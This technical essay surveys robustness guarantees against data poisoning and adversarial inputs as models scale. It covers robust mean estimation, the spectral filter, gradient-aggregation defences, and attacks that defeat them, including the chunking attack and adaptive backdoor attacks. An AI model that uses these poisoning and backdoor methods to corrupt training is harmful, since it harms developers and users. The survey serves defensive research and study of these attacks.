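# Do Robustness Guarantees Survive Scaling to Billions of Parameters?

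## What a robustness guarantee promises and which sizes enter it

A robustness guarantee is a proved limit on what an attacker can do to a machine-learning model by corrupting its training data or altering its inputs. Corrupting the training data, called poisoning, can lower the model's overall accuracy or plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered so that the finished model gets it wrong. A certificate is a guarantee that a program computes for one particular model, input or dataset.

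Researchers developed much of this mathematics for image classifiers, which are much smaller than today's language models with their billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Whether a guarantee is still meaningful at that size depends on which quantity in the theorem grows with the model. This quantity differs between theorems, which is easy to miss because researchers tend to call every such quantity "dimension".

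### The parts of a guarantee

In an invented but typical example, a certificate states that no change of size up to 0.5 to a particular photograph alters a particular classifier's predicted label, and that the chance of the certificate being wrong is at most 0.1%. The guaranteed property is that the label stays the same. The threat model describes the attacker, who may change the photograph in any way that keeps the total change within 0.5, the certified radius.

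Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, divide a threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They advise assuming that the attacker knows exactly how the defence works and keeping secret only what the defender can easily replace, such as fresh random numbers.

A guarantee against poisoning needs a threat model for data instead. *Lecture 15* (Bahng and Zhang, 2026), a set of notes on an MIT lecture by Sam Hopkins, describes a severe one called strong contamination. An attacker with unlimited computing power reads the whole clean dataset and the learning algorithm, then replaces up to a fixed share of the examples, choosing both which to replace and what to put in their place. That share is η (many papers write ε), and the number of corrupted examples is the poison count, k.

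Assumptions describe what the attacker does not touch, usually the clean data. Bahng and Zhang use two extremes to illustrate how much these assumptions matter. If the clean data can follow any distribution, nobody can reliably estimate their average even when only 1% of the points are corrupt, because a few extreme points could be either planted by the attacker or genuine. If all clean points are identical, the problem is trivial because the answer is the majority value. Useful theorems assume something in between, and their assumptions are hard to check because the defender sees the data only after the attack.

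The last part of a guarantee is its failure probability, which is zero for some certificates. Others are computed using random sampling and hold with a stated confidence, typically 99.9% according to *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness (Li, Xie and Li, 2020). In statistical theorems, "with high probability" usually refers to a different risk, that the clean sample was unrepresentative before any attack.

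### Why a failed attack proves little

Most published claims of robustness are measurements, in which researchers tried some attacks and the attacks failed. Random testing provides even weaker evidence. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails once in a billion random inputs. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker who searches deliberately may find one quickly.

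A measured score covers only the attacks in the test. By contrast, *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) proves that a model's expected accuracy is at least its certified accuracy, however an attacker chooses changes within the stated limit. This difference matters in practice for language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that attacks adapted to each defence, some automated and some by people, fully or substantially broke 12 well-known defences.

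Attacks and proofs together bound a classifier's robustness because, as Li and colleagues put it, attacks overestimate robustness and proofs underestimate it. If a classifier withstands every known attack on 60% of test images and proofs cover 35%, its true robust accuracy is somewhere between those figures. Better attacks or better proofs will narrow the gap.

A proof covers only the attacks in its threat model, so an attacker who makes a larger change than the certificate allows has not refuted it. A bound can also be true but too weak to exclude any outcome of interest, and mathematicians call such a bound vacuous. For example, a theorem that limits a model's error rate to 140% is vacuous because an error rate can never exceed 100%.

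### The sizes that all get called dimension

In robustness theorems, d is the length of the vector being studied. In *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2022), d is the number of parameters. In work on altered images it is the number of pixel values, and in work on a network's internal states it is the width of a layer. These numbers can differ by a factor of a million within one model.

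Olmo 3 7B, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient reference model because its developers released both the training data and the weights. Most of the figures below come from its technical report, *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). A token is a word or a piece of one.

| Size | Value for Olmo 3 7B |
|---|---|
| Parameter count (P) | about 7 billion |
| Input | up to 65,536 tokens, from a vocabulary of about 100,000 |
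| Activation width (w) | 4,096 |
| Number of examples (n) | about 6.08 trillion tokens in all; 512 sequences per pretraining step |
| Effective rank of one layer's activations | between 1 and 4,096, depending on the layer and the text |
| VC dimension | trillions, if a formula for simpler networks carried over |

The gradient, the vector of adjustments that training computes at each step, has one entry per parameter. In any theorem about averaging gradients, the dimension d therefore equals the parameter count P.

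Input dimension (m) is easy to count for images. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Text has no such natural count. *The COUNT* (2026), whose experiments use the same training software as Olmo 3, lists a vocabulary of 100,278 tokens. With that vocabulary, the number of possible full-length prompts has roughly 328,000 digits. If the attacker may instead alter the vectors that represent the tokens inside the model, each 4,096 values long, m is about 268 million for the longest prompt.

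Activation width, the length of the vector that a layer produces for one token, grows far more slowly than the parameter count. The 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 has more than four times as many parameters as the smaller version, but its width of 5,120 is only a quarter larger.

What counts as an example also depends on the theorem. Ettinger and colleagues drew most of their pretraining text from a pool of 9.7 billion cleaned web documents. An attacker who planted 1,000 pages there would have k = 1,000 but an η of about one in ten million, so a guarantee stated in η and one stated in k can give opposite impressions of the same attack. For a guarantee about a single training step, the examples are only that step's 512 sequences.

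Effective rank is the total variance of the data divided by the variance in the direction where they vary most. Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Where Should Diffusion Enter a Language Model?*, explain the name with an ideal case in which data vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others. The ratio is then ten, whether the vectors have 100 entries or 4,096. Effective rank matters at scale because many statistical bounds that appear to depend on the dimension d depend on this smaller number instead.

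Effective rank is also easy to misread. In a small experimental language model of width 2,496, *A Single-Layer Model Can Do Language Modeling* (2026) found an effective rank (there called stable rank) of about 40, yet needed 1,131 directions to account for 90% of the variance. The effective rank was low because the strongest direction held about 2.5% of the variance, some sixty times an equal share. The other directions still held nearly all of the variance, and an attacker could use them.

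Researchers also use the term "effective rank" for other quantities. For Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta that is also 4,096 wide, *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) reports an effective rank of about seven. That figure comes from a different formula and measures how strongly the final layer responds to small changes at the first, so it cannot be used in a theorem about how data vary.

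The last size, the VC dimension, is a property of a whole class of yes-or-no classifiers. It is the number of points in the largest set that the class can label in every possible way. Up to constant factors, it determines how many examples a learner needs before accuracy on the training data reliably predicts accuracy on new data.

The VC dimension of a deep network can be larger than its parameter count. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) proved that for ReLU networks, whose units pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero, the largest possible VC dimension grows like weights × layers × the logarithm of the weights. For Olmo 3's seven billion weights and 32 layers, that product is several trillion, before multiplying by an unknown constant. This is only a rough indication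 of scale, because Olmo 3 is a transformer and the theorem does not cover transformers. But several trillion is close to the number of tokens the model trained on, so a bound that needs many times more examples than the VC dimension would be vacuous here.

### Length and direction when d is large

Much of the theory relies on two facts about random vectors with many entries. A standard Gaussian vector consists of d independent random numbers, each drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Its squared length is a sum of d squares that each average 1, so its length is close to √d. The spread around that value stays near 0.7 however large d becomes. With d = 4,096, nearly every such vector has a length between 62 and 66. The typical length is 388 for d = 150,528 and about 84,000 for d = 7 billion.

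Bahng and Zhang note that uncorrupted points already lie about √d from their average, so a poisoning attacker can place a corrupted point just as far out, in any direction, without its distance making it look unusual.

Random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. For random directions in d dimensions, it varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is 0.016 at a width of 4,096 and 0.000012 for a gradient with 7 billion entries. A defender who looks for a planted shift along one random direction will typically see about 1/64 of it at a width of 4,096 and almost none of it in the gradient.

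Real activations are less scattered than this. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) compared what neighbouring layers of a Llama model contributed on different tokens and found that the cosines between these contributions had a standard deviation of 0.033, twice the value for random vectors. Random vectors would have that standard deviation in about 940 dimensions. The same study found that one layer's contributions cluster in roughly 500 to 800 of the 4,096 available dimensions.

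The size of a change also depends on the norm used to measure it, and two norms are standard. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each entry. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change in any single entry. A change that moves all d entries by the same amount has an ℓ2 norm √d times its ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest possible ratio.

For a 224 by 224 image whose values run from 0 to 1, that factor is 388. Shifting every value by one step of a 255-step brightness scale, which nobody would notice, produces an ℓ2 change of about 1.5. An ℓ2 certificate of radius 0.5 covers every change that keeps each value within 0.0013 of the original, a third of one brightness step. Comparing two certified radii therefore requires knowing the norm and input dimension behind each. Neither norm fits text well, and the usual limit there is on the number of tokens the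 attacker may change.

### Five ways to fail with size

A guarantee that works for a small model can stop being useful for a large one in five ways.

1. The error bound grows. A bound proportional to √d carries a factor of 64 when d is the width of Olmo 3 7B and about 84,000 when d is its parameter count. At some point it becomes vacuous.

2. The data needed grow. By the arithmetic in El-Mhamdi and colleagues, the average of n random vectors misses the true mean by about σ√(d/n), where σ is the standard deviation of each entry. For 7 billion entries and 512 sequences that is about 3,700σ, with no attacker present. The formula supposes equal variance in every direction, however. If the gradients had an effective rank of 1,000, the error would be about 1.4 times the standard deviation in the most variable direction.

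3. The computation grows. Deciding exactly whether any allowed change can flip a network's prediction is NP-complete, as Li and colleagues note, and the worst-case time of the exact methods they survey doubles with roughly every added unit. A ReLU network with 32 layers of 4,096 units has 131,072 of them.

4. An assumption stops holding. Many theorems require data whose variance has a known limit. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite evidence that the lengths of gradients on language data follow a power law, so that rare, enormous values are part of the honest data.

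5. The accuracy lost becomes too great. A defender can always secure a model by making it ignore most of its data or its input. El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that for large models a heavy loss is unavoidable. Their case takes the parameter count as the relevant dimension and supposes that secure training is no easier than securely averaging vectors of that length; anyone who rejects either step can resist the conclusion.

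Li and colleagues describe the usual tradeoff in verifying networks. Replacing the exact calculation with a faster approximation produces a certificate in reasonable time, but the certificate covers a much smaller radius than the network actually withstands.

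## Estimating an average when some data are corrupted

Researchers understand these failures best for averaging, and they have largely removed the first one, an error that grows with d. Here d is the length of the vectors being averaged, whatever they represent. In the running example, each vector has a million entries, and an attacker controls 1% of the vectors. Each entry of the clean data varies independently around an unknown mean, following a bell curve with standard deviation 1. The error is the straight-line distance between the estimate and the true mean.

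The attacker works under strong contamination, seeing all the data before replacing a share η of them. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, contrast this with Peter Huber's older model, in which the attacker chooses a noise distribution without seeing the data and can only add points. The strong attacker can also delete genuine points that would have kept the estimate closer to the true average.

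The average can be estimated only if less than half the data are corrupted. Bahng and Zhang show why with two distributions whose means are far apart. If the genuine data come from one, an attacker who controls half the points can replace them with draws from the other, and nobody can tell which half is genuine.

### Why the obvious estimates fail

Moving one point by a distance L moves the plain mean of n points by L/n. Since L has no limit, a single corrupted point can produce an error of any size.

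For single numbers, the median solves this problem. If an attacker places 1% of the numbers far to the right, the median moves from the 50th percentile of the clean data to about the 50.5th, a shift of 0.013 standard deviations. The coordinate-wise median extends this to vectors by taking the median of each entry separately, but it is less accurate when vectors have many entries, because the same planted points can shift every entry at once. The total error grows with the square root of the number of entries, so a shift of 0.013 in each of a million entries produces a total error of about 13.

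Removing outliers by distance does no better. The clean points lie about √d = 1,000 from their mean, so any cutoff has to be at least that large. The textbook chapter *Efficient High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation* describes a cutoff of 10√d, which removes extreme outliers and almost no clean points. But an attacker can put all the planted points 1,000 away in the same direction. They then pass even the tightest usable cutoff and still move the mean by 1% of 1,000, which is 10.

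The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to the data. In effect, every data point pulls on it with the same force, however far away it is, so distant outliers have no extra influence. But the clean points are 1,000 away on all sides, so their pulls almost cancel. When the estimate is a distance t from the true mean, their average pull back is only about t/1,000. The planted 1% pull with a combined force of 0.01, so the forces balance at t = 10.

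The Tukey median is a point close to the middle of the data in every direction. For Gaussian data its error is of order η however large d is, but it is hard to compute. Diakonikolas and Kane describe a method with the same accuracy, which checks a grid of directions that grows exponentially with d. In the example, even 2 to the power d has about 301,000 digits. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2017) reports that Huber complained in 1997 that the recently proposed robust methods seemed unusable even on a table of 2,000 rows and 50 columns.

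### The spectral filter

Two groups independently found a way around this problem in 2016. One was Lai, Rao and Vempala. The other was Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, who introduced the spectral filter in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*.

The filter can leave some planted points in place, because those scattered in random directions mostly cancel out and do little harm. To move the mean, planted points have to lie on the same side, which increases the variance in that direction. If a share η of the points moves the mean by δ, those points must lie δ/η away on average, which adds at least η × (δ/η)² = δ²/η to the variance. The attack that moved the mean by 10 adds 10²/0.01 = 10,000 to a variance that should be 1, so the filter can easily detect the planted points as a group even though each one's distance looks ordinary.

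The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Compute the mean and the covariance matrix of the points that remain.
2. Find the direction in which they vary most, which is the top eigenvector of that matrix.
3. If the variance in that direction is no larger than clean data could plausibly produce, stop and return the mean.
4. Otherwise, measure how far each point lies from the centre along that direction, remove the most extreme points, and start again.

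The fourth step needs care because some extreme points are genuine. For Gaussian data, the filter compares the number of points beyond each distance with the number a bell curve allows, and removes the points beyond a distance where there are far too many. If the data are only known to have bounded variance, there is no such curve to compare against. The filter can instead remove extreme points at random, with probability proportional to their squared distance along the suspicious direction. On average, each round then removes at least as many planted points as genuine ones. Diakonikolas and Kane prove that, with probability at least two thirds, the total loss of genuine points stays within a small multiple of η. If the filter decides independently whether to remove each point, the failure probability becomes exponentially small.

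Lai, Rao and Vempala's algorithm uses the covariance to find the half of the directions where the data vary least. It uses the sample mean as its estimate in those directions, then repeats the procedure in the other half. Its error has an extra factor of √(log d), about 3.7 in the example.

In their 2017 experiments, Diakonikolas and colleagues corrupted 10% of the points in synthetic datasets with 100 to 400 dimensions. The errors of the plain mean, distance pruning and the geometric median all grew with the dimension. The filter's error was almost the same as that of the mean of only the clean points. But the filter needed tuning first, because a direct implementation of the theory removed no outliers in many realistic cases.

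They also planted points in genetic data from about 1,400 Europeans, which researchers had earlier used to recover a rough map of the continent. The filter restored the map, but it also deleted data from some real people, particularly from Eastern Europe and from Turkey, which had only four data points. A rare but genuine group can look just like an attack, and the theorem allows the filter to remove it because the guarantee covers only the overall average.

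### Why the error does not depend on d

The central lemma concerns two distributions within total variation distance η, which means that one can pair draws from the two so that paired draws differ with probability at most η. If both distributions have variance at most σ², their means differ by at most about 2σ√η.

The proof uses paired draws Z and Y, whose means differ by Δ. Only pairs in which Z and Y differ contribute to Δ, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, Δ² is at most η times the average of (Z − Y)². That average is at most 4σ² + Δ², and rearranging gives Δ ≤ 2σ√(η/(1 − η)).

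The lemma is about single numbers, but it can also bound the error of an estimate in many dimensions. That error is a vector, so applying the lemma along the vector's direction bounds its full length, and the bound does not depend on the dimension. Bahng and Zhang apply the lemma to an idealised algorithm that alters at most a share η of the points and leaves no direction with variance above 1. The altered data differ from the clean data in at most a share 2η of the points. In the example, this gives an error of at most 0.29, compared with 10 or more for the simple methods. The filter achieves the same √η rate with a larger constant.

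The attacker can shift the estimate further when less is known about the variance of the clean data. Suppose we know only that this variance is at most 1 in each direction. The true variance in some direction might be close to 0, so the attacker can add 1 to it without being detected by the filter. Setting the added variance δ²/η to 1 gives a shift of δ = √η, or 0.1. If the clean data are Gaussian with variance known to be exactly 1, the attacker can add only about η log(1/η), which is roughly how much deleting the most extreme genuine points would lower the variance. The shift is then η√(log(1/η)), or about 0.02.

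No algorithm can do much better, even with unlimited computing power and data. Bahng and Zhang give a simple example with bounded variance. Either every clean point is 0, or 99% are 0 and 1% are 10. In the second case, the mean is 0.1 and the variance is 0.99. If an attacker replaces the tens with zeros, the two datasets become identical, so any estimate must be wrong by at least 0.05 in one of the cases.

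For Gaussians, the limit arises because nearby distributions overlap. Two bell curves whose centres are 0.025 apart differ by only 1% in total variation, so the attacker can make data from one look like data from the other. *Robust Statistical Estimators with Bounded Empirical Sensitivity* (2026) extends this kind of limit. It proves that if an estimator is accurate on clean data, corruption can shift its output by an amount of order η, because the estimator has to follow real shifts in the data and corruption can imitate such a shift.

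### What still grows with d

The error is independent of d only when there are enough points. The requirements below, from Diakonikolas and colleagues' 2016 and 2017 papers, omit constant factors. The last column also omits logarithmic factors in the number of points.

| Clean data | Error | Points needed | With d = 1 million, η = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance at most 1 in every direction | √η | (d/η) log d | error 0.1, 100 million points |
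| Gaussian-like tails, variance exactly 1 in every direction | η√(log(1/η)) | d/η², times powers of log(d/η) | error 0.02, 10 billion points |
| Gaussian, with the covariance also to be learned | η, times powers of log(1/η) | d²/η², times log factors | error about 0.05 to 0.1, depending on the power of the logarithm; 10 quadrillion points |

The first two figures are mainly due to ordinary sampling error, not robustness. Even without an attacker, the mean of n points misses the truth by about √(d/n). Reducing that error to √η takes d/η points, and reducing it to η takes d/η². The filter needs hardly more data than averaging clean data would for the same accuracy. With only a million points, the sampling error would be about 1, much larger than the 0.1 error due to the attacker.

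Still, these datasets are large. A hundred million points with a million entries each contain 10¹⁴ numbers, or 400 terabytes at four bytes per number.

The second drawback is the amount of computation. The filter can find the covariance matrix's top eigenvector without writing out the matrix. It repeatedly multiplies the data by a vector, and each multiplication takes about nd operations. But Cheng, Diakonikolas and Ge (2018), in *High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation in Nearly-Linear Time*, note that the filter may need on the order of d such multiplications, for a total of nd². In the example that is 10²⁰ operations, a million times as many as a plain average needs. The ratio is even larger for gradients with billions of entries.

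Cheng and colleagues reduced the running time to roughly nd, multiplied by a power of 1/η. Their algorithm starts with a guess at the mean and looks for weights on the points that keep the variance around the guess low in every direction. If such weights exist, the weighted average is a good estimate. If not, the failed search shows which way to move the guess. But the power of 1/η matters in practice, because even a square would multiply the running time by 10,000 when 1% of the data are corrupted.

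Dimension can also affect the error through the covariance, a third route that is easy to overlook. The general error bound is √η times the standard deviation in the most variable direction, which is the square root of the covariance's operator norm. So far that standard deviation has been 1. If every pair of entries instead has a correlation of 1%, each entry still has variance 1, but the entries tend to rise and fall together, and the variance along their shared direction is about 10,000. The standard deviation in that direction is 100, so the error bound is 10, as large as the error the filter was meant to remove. Although d does not appear explicitly in the theorem, the operator norm in this case grows in proportion to d.

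This guarantee does not require knowing the operator norm. *Tractable Gaussian Phase Retrieval with Heavy Tails and Adversarial Corruption* (2026), which uses robust averaging as a building block, notes that a polynomial-time version of the algorithm works without any knowledge of the covariance. A known upper limit on the operator norm allows nearly linear time. Stating the resulting error as a number still requires such a limit, which is hard to estimate reliably from corrupted data.

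### Replacing d with effective rank or sparsity

Real data rarely vary equally in every direction, and then the sample requirement can fall far below d. Diakonikolas, Kane and Pensia (2020), in *Outlier Robust Mean Estimation with Subgaussian Rates via Stability*, proved this for the existing filter. Write R for the effective rank. In units of the standard deviation in the most variable direction, the error is at most of order

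√(R log R / n) + √η + √(log(1/τ)/n),

where τ is the probability of failure. With an effective rank of 1,000, the number of points needed falls from 100 million to about 100,000, apart from the logarithm.

A preliminary step randomly assigns the points to buckets and averages each bucket, and the algorithm then runs the filter on those averages. This removes the log R, but the error stays at √η even for perfectly Gaussian data, because the averaging discards the information that would have allowed a better rate.

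*Statistically Optimal Robust Mean and Covariance Estimation for Anisotropic Gaussians* (Minasyan and Zhivotovskiy, 2023) gives an estimator with the best possible error for Gaussians, √(R/n) + η plus a similar term for the failure probability. The estimator takes a smoothed median in every direction, so its running time is exponential in d. *All-In-One Robust Estimator of the Gaussian Mean* (2020) gives an efficient estimator whose guarantee also uses effective rank, but Minasyan and Zhivotovskiy point out that this guarantee assumes a known covariance and includes the extra √(log(1/η)) factor.

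A low effective rank reduces the number of data points needed, but it does not make the attacker weaker. In the example with 1% correlations, the total variance is a million and the largest variance in any direction is about 10,000, so the effective rank is 100. About 10,000 points are enough, but the error is still 10. The high variance along the shared direction lowers the effective rank, but it also makes corrupted points harder to detect along that direction.

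Sparsity can also help, when the defender knows that at most s entries of the true mean are nonzero but not which ones. For a fixed accuracy, about s log d points then contain enough information, even under attack. With s = 100 and a million dimensions, that is about 1,400 points. The known polynomial-time algorithms need about s² log d, or 140,000. Early versions were too slow to use. In *Outlier-Robust High-Dimensional Sparse Estimation via Iterative Filtering*, Diakonikolas, Karmalkar and colleagues (2019) adapted the filter to produce the first practical ones. Once s exceeds about √d, here 1,000, s² is larger than d and an efficient algorithm gains nothing from sparsity.

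### What efficient algorithms give up

The gap between s and s² seems to arise from requiring an algorithm to be both efficient and robust to an attacker, since without an attacker an efficient algorithm needs only s log d samples. *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart, 2016) proves that no efficient statistical-query algorithm can avoid this quadratic dependence on s in robust sparse estimation. Statistical-query algorithms access the data only through approximate averages of chosen functions, and they include most standard techniques, such as the filter.

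They also proved that, for a Gaussian with known covariance, the filter's error of η√(log(1/η)) is essentially the best that a polynomial-time statistical-query algorithm can achieve. Such an algorithm needs more than polynomial time to reach an error of η. This does not rule out a fast algorithm of another kind, but *Nearly minimax robust estimator of the mean vector* (2022) notes that every known guarantee for a polynomial-time method has the extra √(log(1/η)) factor.

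In practice the loss is small, a factor of 2.1 when the attacker controls 1% of the data and 3.7 when the attacker controls one point in a million. Not knowing the covariance causes a much larger loss. Diakonikolas, Kane and Pensia cite hardness results suggesting that efficient algorithms cannot achieve an error below √η without some assumption about it. An error of √η is 0.1 rather than 0.02 at 1% corruption, and 0.001 rather than 0.000004 at one point in a million.

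These limits change when the attacker is weaker. Diakonikolas and Kane report that a polynomial-time algorithm reaches the full η rate for Gaussians if the attacker can only add points. *Learning Mixture Models via Efficient High-dimensional Sparse Fourier Transforms* (2026) gives a stronger guarantee for an attacker it calls noise-oblivious. If the corrupted share is below a fixed constant, its algorithm can get as close to the true mean as desired, given enough points, which is impossible under strong contamination.

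At the other extreme, *Minimax Rates for Robust Gaussian Mean Estimation Near the Breakdown Point* (2026) studies attackers who control almost half the data. In its proof, an attacker who can corrupt k of N points leaves N − 2k points alone and pairs up the rest. The attacker then replaces one point in each pair with a draw from a rival distribution, whose mean is as plausible as the true one given the untouched points. The pairs then favour neither mean, so each corrupted point also cancels the information in a genuine one. This leaves 98% of the data to learn from at 1% corruption, and 2% at 49% corruption.

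## Robust averaging of gradients in large-model training

Every training step averages gradients, so replacing the plain average with a robust one should limit how far poisoned data can push a model. Here d is the parameter count P, about 7 billion for Olmo 3 7B, and the vectors are the gradients from a single step. The averaging rule is called an aggregator, and its bias is the distance between its output and the mean of the honest gradients.

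Most of this research concerns federated learning, in which many clients compute gradients on their own data and a server combines them. A malicious client, called Byzantine in this literature, can send any vector, whereas someone who poisons an ordinary training set controls only the examples from which the trainer's software computes gradients. That restriction may offer little protection, since El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite a proof that in some linear and logistic regression settings, poisoned data can do as much harm as any attack on gradients. But the proof requires a convex loss, which neural networks do not have.

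### Two classes of aggregator

Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena (2023), in *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions*, divide aggregators into a weak class, whose bias grows with the dimension d, and a strong class, whose bias does not. The table gives their bounds for n gradients, omitting constants and logarithmic factors. The last column gives the bias for 7 billion parameters and 1% corruption, measured in standard deviations of the honest gradients along the direction in which they vary most.

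| Aggregator | Class | Bias | Running time | Bias at d = 7 billion, η = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median, trimmed mean, geometric median | weak | √(ηd) | nd | 8,400 |
| Spectral filter | strong | √η | ηnd³ | 0.1 |
| No-Regret, a variant that reweights points | strong | √η | (n + d³)d | 0.1 |
| Sum of squares | strong | √η | polynomial in n and d | 0.1 |
| Tukey median | strong | √η | NP-hard in d | 0.1 |

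The trimmed mean discards the most extreme values of each entry and averages the rest. As with the coordinate-wise median, small errors in every entry add up. The d³ in the table is the computation the filter needs to find the direction of greatest variance exactly.

A small clean dataset can help, but relying on it alone gives an error that grows with the number of parameters, d. Zhao and Wan (2023), in *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers*, note that earlier methods of this kind have an error of about √(d/N), where N is the number of clean examples. With 10,000 clean examples and 7 billion parameters, that is about 840. Their own method uses the clean data only in the few directions where the untrusted gradients vary suspiciously, and averages the untrusted gradients everywhere else. It works even when attackers control most of the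 machines, provided that they cannot see the clean data. The method still has to find those few directions, so it does not remove the computational problem.

### Splitting gradients into chunks

Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena estimate that one processor core needs about 150 seconds to find the most variable direction when d is 10,000. If the time is proportional to d³, the same calculation for a gradient with 7 billion entries would take over a trillion years. Practical versions of the filter and of No-Regret therefore cut every gradient into chunks of 1,000 entries, clean each chunk separately and join the results.

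This loses the dimension-free guarantee. The attacker can cause an error of order √η in each chunk, and the errors of c chunks combine to √(ηc). Since c is d/1,000, the worst-case bias is again at least of order √(ηd), as Choudhary and colleagues prove. A gradient with 7 billion entries has 7 million chunks, so the bias can be about 2,600 times that of a single chunk.

They tested this on small image classifiers with 320,000 to 1.7 million parameters, trained by 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. Their attack on the chunked filter reduced accuracy from 94% to 7% on handwritten digits, by 70 percentage points on pictures of clothing, and by 62 points on small colour photographs. Earlier attacks had reduced accuracy by less than 5%. No-Regret did no better on the two datasets where it was practical to run. With only 5% of clients malicious, accuracy on the clothing pictures still fell by more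 than 70 points. The measured bias also grew with √d, almost exactly as the theory predicted.

Choudhary and colleagues argue that the computational bottleneck is fundamental. They prove that, for one family of datasets, anyone with a strong aggregator can find the direction in which the data vary most with only about nd extra operations. A fast aggregator would therefore make finding that direction fast too.

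This makes aggregation as hard as direction-finding, but that may not be very hard when there are few gradients. Choudhary and colleagues note that approximate methods take about n²d operations, which is linear in d. For the 512 sequences in one Olmo 3 step, that is about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations, compared with 3 × 10²⁹ for d³. The approximate methods therefore take roughly 500 operations per parameter for each sequence, while computing the gradient of a 1,000-token sequence takes about 6,000.

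Storage is a more serious obstacle, because a robust aggregator needs the individual gradients, which ordinary training sums as it computes them. At four bytes per entry, 512 gradients of Olmo 3 7B would occupy about 14 terabytes.

### Aggregators that run in near-linear time

The near-linear algorithm by Cheng, Diakonikolas and Ge predates the chunking attack, but according to Choudhary and colleagues, its running time includes a factor of (1/η)⁶, where η is the fraction of corrupted inputs. At 1% corruption, that factor is a trillion. They also mention an algorithm without this factor, but its analysis requires knowing how many directions the attacker has corrupted.

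The main reply is RandEigen, which Lee, Kolluri and colleagues (2025) introduced in *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*. Kolluri and Saxena worked on both papers. RandEigen makes two changes to the filter:

1. It multiplies the gradients by a random matrix that shortens them to about 100 log d entries while roughly preserving the distances between them. For 7 billion parameters that is about 2,300 entries. RandEigen looks for outliers among the short vectors, then averages the full gradients that remain.
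2. It does not need to know the variance of honest gradients. Instead of using a preset threshold, it stops when the largest variance no longer changes from one round to the next, or when it has removed too many points.

Lee and colleagues ran RandEigen on whole gradients instead of chunks. Their largest test fine-tuned BERT, a language model with about 134 million parameters, to classify sentences by sentiment. Four of the 20 clients were malicious. Under the attack that defeats chunking, accuracy was 92.7% with RandEigen and 43.7% with the chunked filter. RandEigen took about 1.7 seconds per step, compared with 37 for the filter. With no attack, accuracy was about two percentage points lower with RandEigen than with plain averaging.

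These results show that chunking caused much of the earlier failure. They are weaker evidence that RandEigen is secure, because the attack was designed for aggregators with fixed thresholds and, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge, overfits to those thresholds.

RandEigen's proved bound is also much weaker than the filter's. If the attacker controls at most one gradient in twelve, the theorem limits the expected bias to √20 × (2/η + 2) standard deviations. This bound doesn't depend on d, but it grows as the corrupted fraction η shrinks. At 1% corruption it is about 900, while the filter's rate gives 0.1. At 0.1% it is about 9,000, which is worse than the weak class's √(ηd) of about 2,600 for 7 billion parameters. Lee and colleagues call the bias near-optimal because they treat η as a fixed constant.

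So RandEigen restores independence from d and near-linear time, but not the √η rate. A sharper analysis might show that the algorithm performs better than its theorem guarantees. Using it at scale may also weaken the guarantee. *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* (2025) reports having to partition large layers even with RandEigen. Splitting a gradient into 100 parts can multiply the worst-case bias by ten.

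Random projection can speed up the weak class too. *Dimensionality Reduction for Robust Federated Learning* (Zuo, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies it to aggregators based on the distances between gradients, such as the geometric median. The server's running time becomes proportional to nd, the time needed just to read the gradients. But the squared error is still proportional to the total variance of the honest gradients plus a term for disagreement between clients. If each entry has a fixed variance, the total variance grows with d, so these aggregators remain weak.

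Defences based on variance also have limits that faster computation cannot remove. *SpectralKrum* (2025) tested a spectral defence and eight alternatives against seven families of attack. Spectral defences helped when malicious gradients added variance in new directions, but gave no advantage when malicious gradients stayed within the directions where honest gradients already varied.

A small bias at every step does not guarantee a clean model either. Zuo and colleagues prove a typical result, that over the whole of training the honest gradient becomes small on average, down to a floor set by the aggregator's error. A model with a backdoor can satisfy this, because if it behaves correctly on all clean data, the honest gradient is close to zero and does not steer training away from the backdoor. Lee and colleagues warn that attacks might succeed with little bias at each step, and *Hammer and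 Anvil* (2025) reports adaptive backdoor attacks that overcame an aggregator with a proven limit on malicious influence.

### When honest gradients disagree

El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that every aggregator, however much computation it uses, has a worst-case error of at least about ηΔ when η is small. They assume only that each honest vector lies within a distance Δ of the origin.

The proof uses two opposite vectors of length Δ. Suppose that 999 of 1,000 users send the first vector and one user sends the second. If that one user is malicious, the honest mean is exactly the first vector. If that user is honest and one of the other 999 is malicious, the honest mean shifts by about 2Δ/1,000. The server receives the same data in both cases, so its answer must be wrong by at least Δ/1,000 in one of them.

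In their example, a model has d = 10¹² parameters and one user in a thousand is malicious. They take Δ to be of order √d, which is a million, so the error is at least 1,000 and its square at least 10⁶. These numbers seem large partly because an honest gradient can itself have a length of about a million, and an error of 1,000 is only a thousandth of that.

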